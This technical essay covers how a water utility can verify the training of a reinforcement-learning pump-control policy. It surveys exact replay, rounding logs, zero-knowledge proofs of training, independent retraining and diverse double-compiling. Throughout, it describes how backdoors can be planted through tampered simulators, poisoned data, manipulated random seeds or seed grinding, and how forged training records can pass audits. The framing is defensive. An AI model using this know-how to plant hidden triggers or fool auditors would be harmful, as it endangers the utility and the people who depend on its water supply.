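Training a neural network consists mostly of computing long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same seed, the same software and every deterministic setting switched on. The weights still diverged between GPU types, although repeated runs on a single type were identical.

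*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several less obvious ways in which chips also differ. Some hardware computes a × b + c in one step and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed gives different random sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU because each has its own generator. Software is another source of differences. *Mojo* (2026) notes that GPU libraries choose among several routines for the same operation while the program runs, and that a minor upgrade can change the choice even if the user's code stays the same.

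A difference in the last digit matters because every update starts from the previous update's weights. Reinforcement learning amplifies the difference because the policy also produces its own training data. Suppose the pump policy rates "run pump 2" and "run none" almost equally at some point in a simulated day. If a rounding difference changes the choice, the tank level differs from then on, and the two runs learn from different experience.

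The simulator can be a source of variation too. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, rolled a simulated ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes, using seven robot simulators that run many copies of a scene in parallel on a GPU. They fixed the seeds and switched off all deliberate randomness. In three of the seven, the cubes' final positions still changed from one run to the next, by 1.4 to 11.5 centimetres on average, for cubes two centimetres wide. In two others, Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the parallel copies differed from each other by more than four centimetres, but the run as a whole repeated itself. That is good enough for a replay, which only needs the second run to match the first. (Zhang and colleagues measured to a hundredth of a centimetre, which is a long way from bit for bit.)

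Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* states that the simulator gives identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and version, but that results can differ between hardware configurations. It also warns against changing physical parameters during a run, since this can alter the order of operations on the GPU.

To save time, training programs often run many copies of a simulator in separate processes and learn from whichever finishes first. This also makes training harder to reproduce, because the order in which copies finish depends on what else the computer is doing, which no seed controls. The trainer can wait for every copy and sort the results by copy number, though this takes longer. Random draws must also not depend on the order in which copies run. In *ReForge* (2026), a simulator for video streaming computes each random number from the seed and the number's position,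 so 50 copies running in parallel on a GPU produce the same episodes as 50 copies running one after another on an ordinary processor.

Training is easier to reproduce for the water utility than for a robotics laboratory. Collisions in a robot simulation magnify tiny differences, but an error of a billionth of a metre in a simulated tank level stays about that size unless it changes a pump decision. A hydraulic engine can also run on an ordinary processor. According to the documentation of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, its simulations are deterministic apart from an optional sensor-noise feature. A single-threaded hydraulic engine should be equally repeatable, though the vendor would do well to test this before promising it in a contract.

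### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor with a different GPU to be able to repeat a training run exactly. Hardware differences begin in the last digits of a calculation, so calculating with extra digits and then rounding them away removes most of these differences. Rounding fails when a result lies next to the midpoint between two permitted values, and a single mismatch is enough to make two training runs diverge. One of their examples adds 10.02, 13.1628… and 0.2. Depending on the order of addition, the 32-bit sums differ by about two millionths, but they lie on either side of a midpoint, so 16-bit rounding gives 23.375 for one and 23.391 for the other.

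Their method therefore has the trainer write down which way it rounded.

1. The client, the trainer and any later auditor use the same data, settings and random numbers.
2. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, both when the network computes its answer and when the program works backwards to adjust the weights.
3. For each value, the trainer logs "up" or "down" if the value was close to a midpoint, and "ignore" if it was not.
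4. The auditor repeats the training on its own hardware. Where the log has "up" or "down" and the auditor's own rounding went the other way, it copies the trainer's choice.
5. At regular intervals both sides hash their weights. They arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that public signature logs also use, and compare the two root hashes.
6. If the roots differ, they search down the tree by halves until they reach the first interval where they started with the same weights and ended with different ones.

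For a dispute over a million updates, the search takes about 20 comparisons, after which a judge needs to rerun only one short stretch of training to see who is wrong. The search also protects the vendor, because an auditor who alleges that the training was improper has to identify where it went wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. With an unoptimised prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The main burden is the size of the log. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte, or 1.6 bits each. Even so, the log for a single training step took up 105 MB for ResNet-50 and 22 MB for GPT-2, and ordinary compression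 reduced this only to 96 and 20 MB. The auditor used almost none of the log, because it had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

A dishonest trainer could misuse the log. If the auditor copies n rounding choices, the trainer can choose among up to 2ⁿ slightly different models. However, all of these models come from the agreed recipe, and rounding differences moved the weights by a distance of only about 1.1, compared with 133 for reordering the training data. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that a trainer could use this choice to plant a particular backdoor, but they leave the full analysis to later work.

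### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

Newer systems don't need the log because they make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library of such operations from the company Gensyn. With RepOps, large matrix multiplications took less than 30% longer than usual, and training a language model with about a billion weights took around 60% longer. Verde also reduces how much the referee has to recompute. Once the referee knows which update the two trainers disagree on, it finds the first operation in that update on which they differ and recomputes only that. A referee with very modest hardware can then settle the dispute, and the client gets the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest.

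Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, used a later version of RepOps to train a complete language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on an ordinary processor, a consumer NVIDIA card or an Apple computer and get exactly the published result. The run used 48 high-end GPUs for about a month and took roughly five times as much computing time as well-optimised conventional training. This overhead is much larger than Verde's 60%, partly because the comparison is with a faster baseline. The extra computing time is a serious drawback for large models, but a pump policy is so small that the vendor might not notice it.

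In reinforcement learning, most of the recent progress concerns language models. There, the software that generates answers is usually different from the software that learns from them, and the two round numbers differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that when a trainer recomputed the probabilities of a model's answers, only 1.0 to 47.7% matched bit for bit. One cause is that the software selects its routines based on how many requests it handles at once. Detent fixes the few values that determine this selection. With this change, all the probabilities matched, seeded runs of models with up to 70 billion weights replayed exactly, and generating answers took only 1.03 times as long as with standard settings. Earlier deterministic modes made serving language models 1.67 to 10.3 times slower.

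A plant policy has the same weak point. It acts on one state at a time in the simulator but learns from batches of several hundred, and the library may use different routines for the two. Detent's guarantee holds for one installation and software version, so it would not by itself let an auditor use a different chip.

Liu's study comes closest to covering a control policy. Liu kept a hash-chained record of every state, action and reward, then replayed the recorded actions in the simulator and confirmed that they led to the recorded results. This verifies the log of what happened in the simulator but does not rebuild the weights. Liu notes that the method cannot show that the record keeper was honest, and did not test replay on different hardware. All the parts exist for a full, exact replay of a control policy's training, across different chips and with the simulator included, but no one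 has published a demonstration.

### Replaying the pump policy

For a network of the size that control tasks usually need, even the older rounding log is manageable. Take two hidden layers of 256 units, 10 outputs, batches of 256 examples and one million updates. Each example produces 256 + 256 + 10 = 522 values on the way forward and as many on the way back, so the log takes

10⁶ × 256 × (2 × 522) × 1.6 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits ≈ 53 GB

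before compression. That fits on a cheap memory stick. Many training algorithms adjust a second network alongside the policy, one that estimates future reward, and this would roughly double the figure. The log would also have to include the calculations with which the policy chooses its actions in the simulator, because one different action changes everything that follows.

The utility does not need the log if the auditor uses the same type of chip as the vendor, with the same library versions, the same number of parallel threads, and deterministic settings. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results this way on each of their GPU types. A network with about 70,000 weights can be trained on an ordinary processor, so the vendor could name a common server model in the contract. The log, or a fixed-order library, becomes worthwhile when the auditor cannot obtain that chip, which could easily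 happen if a utility wants to recheck a policy ten years later.

In ordinary training, the dataset exists before the run starts, so the trainer can commit to it with a hash. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed such advance commitments but found no obvious way to extend them to reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during training. With a repeatable simulator, the simulator version, the consumption records and the seed together determine every simulated day, so a vendor that commits to these three has in effect committed to the data.

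The auditor then has to run the simulator itself. If the auditor only recomputes the updates from the vendor's recorded batches, a vendor that doctored those batches will pass, because the doctored data do produce the delivered weights.

### Training records and how attackers forge them

Repeating the whole training run is practical for a pump policy but not for a large model, so researchers have looked for evidence that takes less computation to check. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) has the trainer save the model's weights at intervals, along with the data used in between. A verifier picks some intervals, usually those with the largest changes in the weights, and recomputes them. Because results vary with hardware, the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded one.

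An attacker can exploit this tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described an attacker who has a finished model and forges a training record for it. The attacker makes up a series of intermediate weights that lie close together, then alters the training data slightly so that each update hardly moves the weights. The verifier's recomputed weights then fall within the tolerance, and the forged record passes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined these attacks and why they work.

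Those forgers wanted to claim a model that somebody else had trained, but their success also matters to the utility. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if two different records can lead to the same model, nobody can tell from a record which data trained it. A pump vendor could in principle train with a backdoor and hand over a clean training record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added further checks, including one that relies on models briefly memorising the data they have just seen. Srivastava and colleagues object that this last check works only for supervised learning, in which every example comes with a correct answer, and that models may not always memorise data in this way.

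If training can be replayed exactly, the auditor doesn't have to allow for small differences, which a forger could otherwise exploit. The auditor must still decide how many intervals to replay. If a trainer falsified a share q of the intervals and the auditor replays m of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − q)ᵐ. If 10% are false, 44 replays catch the trainer 99% of the time. If only one in a thousand is false, 44 replays would probably miss it, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points can be enough for a backdoor.

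In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce this risk by recording a fingerprint of the weights at every update. They multiply the weights by fixed random directions and hash the result, so a small, concentrated change would show in the fingerprint. To avoid this, a trainer would have to alter many weights, which makes the tampering easier to catch in a random replay. Training a language model with two billion weights took at most 19% longer with this method. The fast version depends on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate a disguised program, which is a strong assumption because the program runs on the trainer's own machine.

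Random checks work only if the trainer cannot predict them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method familiar from election audits. The party under audit first publishes a commitment to its records, and a later public random number determines which records the auditor checks. For a pump policy, the utility can skip the sampling and replay the whole training run.

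### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. A proof of training would let the vendor keep its simulator and methods secret, and the utility would need neither an auditor nor matching hardware. Checking such a proof is fast. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop verified the proof for an entire run in 0.18 seconds.

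Producing the proof is the slow part. In the same system, this took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, even though the run adjusted only a small add-on to a language model. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs 882 seconds for one update of an image network with 10 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026). At that rate, a million updates would take 28 years. Another system, zkDL, is much faster for a network of that size: *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds, and Liu and Sharma report less than one second per update. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself.

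The pump network is about 140 times smaller than those test networks, so a proof of its updates might take days or weeks instead of decades. That proof would cover the learning but not the simulation. The vendor would also have to prove that a hydraulic engine solved its equations correctly for every simulated minute, and none of these systems produces a proof like that. *ReplayAudit* (2026) points out that a proof of this type is only as good as the relations encoded in it. zkLLMPoT is fast because it certifies the outcome of training instead of every step, which may not be enough for a utility that worries about what happened during training. For now, rerunning the recipe takes far less computation and covers more, if the vendor will show its recipe to an auditor.

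### A backdoor that replays perfectly

Suppose the vendor trains in good faith with the tampered version 4.2 of the hydraulic engine. The auditor installs the same version, because the recipe names it, and repeats the run. Every simulated day is identical in the two runs. After a million updates, the two weight files have the same hash, and both contain the backdoor.

The check correctly confirmed that the vendor followed the recipe. It would also pass if the two years of operating data contained false readings, or if someone at the vendor had written a harmful exception into the reward code before both sides signed the recipe. Copying the vendor's set-up more faithfully makes it more certain that the auditor will copy the flaw too. Replacing the simulator or other components would break the exact match, so that step belongs to a different safeguard, independent retraining.

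### A trainer who chooses the seed

In the second hard example, the simulator and data are clean, the recipe is harmless, and the vendor follows it exactly, choosing only the random numbers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The training method they studied draws a set of random features, which work like a fixed first layer, and then learns how to combine them. The attacker draws these features from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, then trains honestly on the agreed data. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the model's decision on any input by changing the input slightly. Without the pattern, no efficient program can tell the model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the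 weights, the training data and the random numbers, as long as a well-studied mathematical problem remains hard. Replaying the training with the attacker's random numbers would reproduce the model exactly, so the replay would not reveal the backdoor.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and the threat may be smaller than it sounds. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the constructions an attacker without the secret can do better than one who has it. Their own construction works for deep networks and gives the holder of the secret a large advantage, again by changing only the random numbers behind the first layer. The secret is a pattern z that the attacker can add to any input x while barely changing the output, even though x and x + z represent very different plant states.

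This result depends on a first layer that stays fixed during training and compresses many inputs into far fewer values. The difference from an honest model shrinks roughly with √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs and m the number of values after the first layer. The theorem does not apply to the pump policy, because its first layer expands about 10 inputs into 256 units and is trained like the others. The theorem could become relevant for a plant that feeds thousands of measurements through a fixed random layer.

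In a cruder attack that needs no mathematics, a dishonest vendor could run the recipe with 10,000 different seeds, search each policy for weaknesses and deliver the one that suits it best. This is feasible because a small policy takes little compute to train. Cryptographers call this grinding. The vendor can find a flaw that occurs in only one honest run in thousands, such as shutting off every pump at some odd combination of readings, but it cannot plant a response of its own design. Nobody seems to have measured how useful such flaws would be to an attacker. Useful flaws are at least plausible, since *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents evidence that all trained networks contain directions that an attacker can exploit like a backdoor without having planted anything.

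Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three remedies for a manipulated choice of random numbers. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, in which case one honest server is enough. The last idea is simple to carry out for two parties:

1. The vendor and the utility sign the recipe with the seed left blank.
2. The vendor picks a random number a and sends its hash, which fixes a without revealing it.
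3. The utility picks a random number b and sends it openly.
4. The vendor reveals a, and the utility checks it against the hash.
5. Both compute the seed as the hash of a, b and the recipe.

Neither side can steer the result, because the vendor chose a before it knew b, and the utility chose b without knowing a. A public source of random numbers can supply b instead of the utility. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses the latest block of a blockchain in a similar way.

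Because reinforcement learning is erratic, a vendor can always report that a run failed and ask for a new seed, which lets it choose among results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which addresses the same trick during inference, assumes a limited number of retries that an auditor can inspect. For the pump policy, the two sides could derive ten seeds at the outset and agree that the vendor delivers whichever policy scores best on fixed test days, so the vendor gets ten attempts but can't choose among them.

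The training program must also draw all its random numbers from the agreed seed. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) found machine-learning software that sets its seed from a fixed string or the system clock. A vendor could also bypass the agreed seed by loading the initial weights from a file, so the auditor should generate those weights too.

A fair seed does not protect against a recipe that the vendor wrote with bad intentions. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that their remedies suit a client who buys only computing power, and that a provider who also supplies the expertise is considerably harder to guard against. The pump vendor is such a provider because it designs the reward, selects the training days and builds the plant model. A competent, independent reviewer therefore has to read the recipe before the utility signs it.

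### Verdict on the six cases

1. **Swapped or edited policy:** Exact replay exposes this, because the edited weights do not come out of the recipe. Checking a signature is much cheaper, but replay still works if the attacker has stolen the vendor's signing key. Statistical reproduction misses it.
2. **Altered dataset or simulator in storage:** The result depends on whose copy the auditor uses. With the vendor's altered copy the run matches and the change stays hidden. With the utility's own export and a simulator straight from its developer, the weights differ and a search finds the first affected update.
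3. **Trainer who departs from the recipe:** This is what exact replay is for, and here it beats an ordinary signature. The auditor has to rerun the simulator as well as the updates, and both sides have to choose the seed together.
4. **Simulator that is malicious as released:** Replay fails and reproduces the backdoor exactly.
5. **Operating data that are false before anyone records them:** Replay fails for the same reason.
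6. **Corrupt shared component:** Replay usually fails, since an exact match normally requires the same library versions on both sides. It can succeed if only the vendor's copy is corrupt. Fixed-order arithmetic opens up another possibility, because two teams could write the same operations separately and still expect identical bits, so that tampering in one version would show up as a mismatch. RepOps does not yet offer this, as a single company wrote it for all types of chip.

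## Independent retraining by a second party

In independent retraining, a second party, such as an engineering consultancy or a university group, trains its own policy for the same pumps and reuses as little of the vendor's material as it can. Exact replay, by contrast, reproduces the effects of a malicious simulator or a false reading because it reuses them. If the vendor trained with a tampered hydraulic engine and the second party used a clean one, the second policy doesn't contain the resulting backdoor. The utility can then compare the two policies, or run the second instead of the first.

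A separate company is independent only if the two parties share no component that could carry the corruption. Two firms with no contact may have downloaded the same training library, and a backdoor in that library would reach both. The same firms would still be independent with respect to a dishonest engineer at one of them.

### Four degrees of independence

The second party can replace a little or a lot of what the vendor used. Each row of the table adds one replacement to those in the rows above. The numbers refer to the six corruption cases.

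| The second party replaces | Its policy escapes | Its policy still inherits |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed | A swapped or edited policy (1) and a trainer who departs from the recipe (3) | Everything in the shared simulator, data and libraries (2, 4, 5, 6) |
| Code, libraries and settings | A corrupt training library or downloaded policy (6) | A bad simulator or bad data (2, 4, 5) |
| The simulator | A simulator that was malicious as released (4) or that someone altered in storage (2) | False or altered operating data (2, 5) |
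| The operating data | False readings (5) and altered records (2) | Errors in whatever both parties still share, such as the plant drawings |

Saying that the second policy "escapes" the tampering means only that this policy is clean. To expose the tampering in the vendor's policy, someone also has to notice a difference between the two.

Retraining with a new seed does not protect against corrupt inputs. Rathbun and colleagues repeated their simulator attack with five seeds, and the standard deviation of its success rate was at most about two percentage points on the three standard control tasks. A new seed does not protect against corrupt code either. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an attack hidden in the code that computes the training error. The code plants the backdoor whenever anyone trains with it, even though the attacker sees neither the data nor the finished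 model.

A second party that writes its own code must also write its own reward from the utility's stated aims, because the vendor's reward file might contain a harmful exception. It must also start from random weights. Developers often adapt a finished network to save time, but a backdoor can survive this. In *BadNets* (2017), researchers retrained a backdoored network for US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, and it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. *ImpNet* (2022) showed that the compiler, which turns the finished network into machine code, can also insert a backdoor.

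Retraining with different settings may make a policy harder to poison. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured the share of training examples an attacker must corrupt before a network suddenly starts to learn a backdoor. Because they could not know which attack to expect, they tested with an artificial backdoor that a network learns more easily than any realistic one. Its trigger covered 5 to 10% of each input. They then searched for settings that raised the share an attacker must corrupt while keeping accuracy high. The best settings made networks three to five times more resistant to several kinds of backdoor, with a slight loss of accuracy.

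This finding helps the utility less than it seems to. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied image and text models and assumed a trusted training environment, so their result covers poisoned data but not a malicious trainer or simulator. Their attacker also needed more resources for each extra example, such as more fake accounts on a website. If a backdoor in the utility's data needed 10,000 of the million rows, better settings might raise that to 50,000, but an intruder in the shared folder could alter 50,000 rows with a script as easily as 10,000.

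To replace the simulator, the second party has to build its own plant model in another engine, using the utility's drawings rather than the vendor's files. It would normally calibrate that model on the utility's records, so a false level reading in those records would still mislead both parties. Separate data are the hardest to get because there is only one plant. The second party could install its own level gauge, clamp-on flow meters and logger, but it would need to record for a year to cover every season. Measuring for a few weeks is more realistic, and those data could be used to check the old records but not to replace them.

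### Comparing two honest policies

Untampered policies for the same plant routinely choose different actions, as Liu's did. Many of these differences don't matter. For example, starting a pump now or ten minutes later fills the tank equally well. A simple count of differing actions is therefore mostly noise.

A more useful comparison tests both policies on the same set of states, some from held-back days and some with unusual combinations of readings. From each state where the policies choose different actions, the simulator runs forward for six hours, once under each policy. If one policy keeps the tank at seven metres and the other lets it fall to three, an engineer should look at that state.

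The utility can also compare behaviour over whole simulated days. On 100 days that neither party trained on, it records the electricity used per cubic metre, the lowest tank level and the number of pump starts. It then needs to know how much difference is normal. The second party can find out by training, say, ten clean policies with different seeds and calculating the mean m and standard deviation s of each measure. The vendor's value x is suspicious if

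|x − m| > k · s,

where k is usually 2 or 3.

In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments, a tolerance of k = 2 would have caught the backdoored policies on the two robot tasks but not on the three standard tasks. On the standard tasks, the backdoored policies' scores were 0.2, 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations from the clean average. On the robot tasks, where clean runs varied much less, they were 2.5 and 5.6 standard deviations below it. These multiples are rough because each task had only five seeds. An older attack that the researchers adapted for comparison was much less subtle, and on one standard task it lowered the score by about 12 standard deviations.

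Greater independence makes the comparison less sensitive. A second simulation engine gives slightly different tank levels, and different training settings produce different behavior, so the two parties' policies will differ even without tampering. The utility has to widen the tolerance to avoid constant false alarms, which makes a backdoor easier to miss. The comparison is most sensitive when the two parties share nearly everything, but then both policies may contain the same backdoor.

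### The chance of hitting the trigger

Searching for a trigger follows the same arithmetic as spot-checking training intervals. If the trigger appears in a fraction p of test states, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a trigger is present in a fraction p of states, it takes about 3/p random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. That is about 300 tests for a trigger in 1% of states and three million for one in a million states. Testing every one-minute step for a year would have a 59% chance of missing the rarer trigger.

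The attacker decides how small p is. Suppose the tank level, the consumption and the daily running times of the four pumps can each take 100 distinguishable values. With 1,440 minutes in a day, 12 months, five possible previous actions and the stale-water flag, the pump policy has about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. If the trigger is exactly one of them, a graphics processor that evaluates 100 million random inputs a second would need about 160 years for a 95% chance of finding it.

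Real triggers are probably broader, because the attacker has to reproduce them in a working plant and because networks tend to respond alike to similar inputs. A random search would hit a trigger a million times broader in less than two hours, so it is worth running. But whoever runs it also has to recognise a hit. The backdoored action is one disagreement among millions of benign ones, and running the simulator forward from each to check it would take far longer than evaluating the policies.

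### Mystery shopping

A tester who has the policy's weights can use them to construct suspicious inputs, which works better than drawing inputs at random. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, did this for image classifiers. They imagine a consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer and orders a model from a commercial training service. The service may secretly add pictures of something unrelated to one category, for example fruit labelled "horse". The authority supplies the data and the recipe, so it can train reference models of its own:

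1. It trains 14 clean models with different seeds and 14 models with backdoors that it plants itself.
2. It measures the distance between two models by how differently they respond to a common set of inputs.
3. It gives each model a score, which is the median of its distances from the clean models.
4. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, and applies this threshold to the model it bought.

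Berta and colleagues score the method by adding the share of poisoned models it catches to the share of clean models it passes, then subtracting one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect method scores 1. The method reached 1 in many settings, particularly when the authority ordered a model trained to withstand small changes to its inputs. A service that knows the method can train its poisoned model to imitate a clean one. On a mixture of ordinary and imitating backdoors, the best score was 0.72, equivalent to judging 86% of models correctly when half are poisoned.

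That best score depended on constructed inputs. The authority searched for pictures that the delivered model confidently assigned to a category but that looked unlike the category's normal members. For one poisoned "horse" category, the search produced images resembling fruit. Ordinary test pictures scored only 0.48 on the same mixture. In most of the other experiments, random inputs did worst, as expected from the sampling arithmetic.

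The method would be harder to apply to a pump policy. Berta and colleagues' clean models were typically right on 94% of pictures in one dataset, and any two classifiers that accurate must agree on at least 88% of them. Liu's clean control policies agreed on only about half of their actions, so clean pump policies would vary much more and a poisoned one would stand out less. The method takes roughly 100 times as much computing as training one model, but that is practical for a network as small as the pump policy. The experiment would be easy to repeat with control policies and is worth repeating.

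Mystery shopping also tests the service rather than the models its customers use, since the authority never uses the model it ordered. A service that suspects a test can behave honestly for that order. A careless service could also fail the test because it trained for too few rounds.

### Diverse double-compiling and its premises

Software engineers can use a comparison to detect a very similar kind of hidden tampering with certainty, given a few assumptions. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a corrupt compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it translates, including later versions of itself. Nobody can find this backdoor by reading source code, because only the machine code contains it.

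*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to detect a compiler that contains something missing from its source code. To check a suspect compiler A, the tester compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler T. The resulting compiler should behave exactly as A is supposed to, although its machine code differs. The tester then uses it to compile A's source code again and compares the output with A, bit for bit. A never runs during the test, so it cannot influence the outcome. If the files match, A contains nothing that is missing from its source code. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the widely used gcc as compiler T.

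For a policy, the recipe would correspond to the source code, the training software and simulator to the compiler, and the weights to the machine code. Wheeler's argument has four premises.

1. *Compiler T has no trigger that affects this job.* This carries over reasonably well. The second party must be free of the vendor's corruption, though neither party has to be perfect.
2. *Both compilers understand the source code in the same way.* C has a published standard, so programs from two correct compilers print the same answer to 2 + 2. No standard fixes which action a training recipe must produce in each state. "Find a policy with a high reward" has many correct answers, and this premise fails.
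3. *Everything else that affects the output is the same, such as options and libraries.* Two trainers could arrange this, but every library they share is another component that could carry the corruption into both policies.
4. *The compiler gives the same output each time.* Training can meet this condition with the precautions for exact replay, though a different simulator or algorithm will still give different weights.

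The method also depends on a compiler's ability to translate its own source code, which is why the second translation produces a file identical to A. A pump policy does not train pump policies, so retraining has no second step to remove the differences that arise without tampering.

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds that the compiler's own source code is the only input that matters in the test. With a policy, any of 10¹⁷ inputs could be the trigger. The technique can still protect the tools, since Wheeler explains how to extend it to all the software on a machine. The utility could use it to confirm that the hydraulic engine and training library match their source code, but somebody would still have to read that code.

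### Running the second policy

Comparing the two policies catches clumsy tampering but will usually miss a careful backdoor. The utility gains more by running the second party's policy, because a trigger works only on a policy that learned to respond to it. To any other policy, the trigger is an odd combination of readings. This protection doesn't depend on p, and it works even if nobody discovers the backdoor. A clean policy may still react badly to readings unlike anything in its training, but the attacker did not choose that reaction.

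Wheeler considered the same idea for compilers and asked why people don't use the trusted one all the time. His dissertation answers that the trusted compiler may be slow or lack features, and that if users always rely on it, an attacker will go after it instead. The second reason applies directly to policies. If everybody knows that the utility runs the consultancy's policy, an attacker will target the consultancy.

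The utility could reduce this risk by drawing lots. Both parties deliver their policies, and a random number that neither can predict then decides which one runs the pumps. An attacker inside one party has a 50% chance of getting a backdoor into operation, and would have to corrupt both to be sure. This only makes sense if the utility trusts the two about equally. If it has particular reason to doubt the vendor, running the second policy is better than tossing a coin. (A plant can also run both policies side by side, which raises problems of its own.)

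### Two simulators with one engine

All of this assumes that the second party avoided the corrupt component, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose the vendor builds its plant model in WaterGEMS, from the software company Bentley, and the second party chooses MIKE URBAN, from the Danish company DHI. The two products have different screens and file formats, but according to Bentley's *EPANET 2.2 Engine Compatibility*, the core calculations in WaterGEMS build on EPANET, the US Environmental Protection Agency's public hydraulic engine. DHI's *MIKE URBAN EPANET API* describes the same origin for MIKE URBAN's calculations. Each company has added its own features, so a backdoor that someone inserted at Bentley would not reach DHI's customers, but one in the EPANET code could reach both companies' customers.

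Research tools have the same problem. The water-supply task in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of reinforcement-learning tests, runs on EPANET. EPyT-Flow, the training environment in *A Toolbox for Supporting Research on AI in Water Distribution Networks* (2024), also runs on EPANET.

*Dual Solution Engines for a Water System Model Require a Flexible API* (Hirrel, 2023) presents TdhNet, a program whose engine shares no code with EPANET and solves the equations by a different method. TdhNet can run either its own engine or EPANET's on the same input. However, both engines work with TdhNet's routines for tank levels over time, so a fault in those routines could affect both results. A second party that wants full separation should run EPANET outside TdhNet.

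The US EPA's WNTR package offers a partly separate alternative. According to US EPA's *Software framework and limitations*, it contains one simulator that calls EPANET and another named WNTRSimulator. WNTRSimulator has its own equation solver, according to US EPA's *WNTRSimulator*, but both simulators read the same model of the network.

The second party could also use an old copy of EPANET. Wheeler recommends tools that are older than what they test, since an attacker could hardly have rigged them to target it, and advises taking them from protected original media rather than the internet. EPANET 2.0 came out long before anyone trained pump policies by reinforcement learning. An old copy would not contain a recently added backdoor, but it would still have any older flaw.

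Comparing the engines' calculations is a much more precise test than comparing policies. Policies may legitimately differ, but two engines given the same tank level, consumption and pump command should calculate nearly the same next level. The attacker also cannot make the tampering very rare, because a policy learns a response only if the trigger appears often enough during training. In Rathbun and colleagues' main tests, the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. At that rate, if the second party recalculated 300 randomly chosen steps from the training log with another engine, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one triggered step.

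This check requires a log of what the policy received from the simulator, including any deliberate random variation, which would otherwise look like tampering. Simulators also give different results for legitimate reasons. Hirrel points out that EPANET treats a closed pipe as one with a very high resistance, so a little water can still reach customers whom the closure should have cut off, whereas TdhNet removes the pipe from the calculation. The tolerance has to allow for such differences, and an attacker could try to disguise tampering as one of them. Even so, recalculating training steps looks like the most promising use of a second simulator, and it seems to be untested.

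### One source of records

Most plants store their measurements in a single database, called a historian. If the utility gives both parties an export from it, a tampered level sensor corrupts the data both receive. Even with its own code and engine, the second party may reach the same conclusion as the vendor because it used the same false measurements. Agreement between the two policies would then make the utility more confident in a bad result.

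Errors in a utility's data historian can also affect both a second party's retraining and its tests. If the second party learned its simulator from those records, as in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, the simulator would reproduce the errors even though its software was new, and testing the policy in it would not reveal them.

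The utility may already have records that did not pass through the historian. The electricity supplier has its own meter at the pumping station, and an intruder who falsified the pumps' logged power use would probably not have altered the supplier's bills. The utility can also check the historian's data against paper logbooks and customers' water meters. These records are too coarse to train a policy on but good enough to show that a month of one-minute data is wrong.

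### One AI coding assistant

Both parties will probably have an AI system write much of their code. If they use the same system, they may end up with two versions of the same program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how similar AI-written programs are by repeating a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

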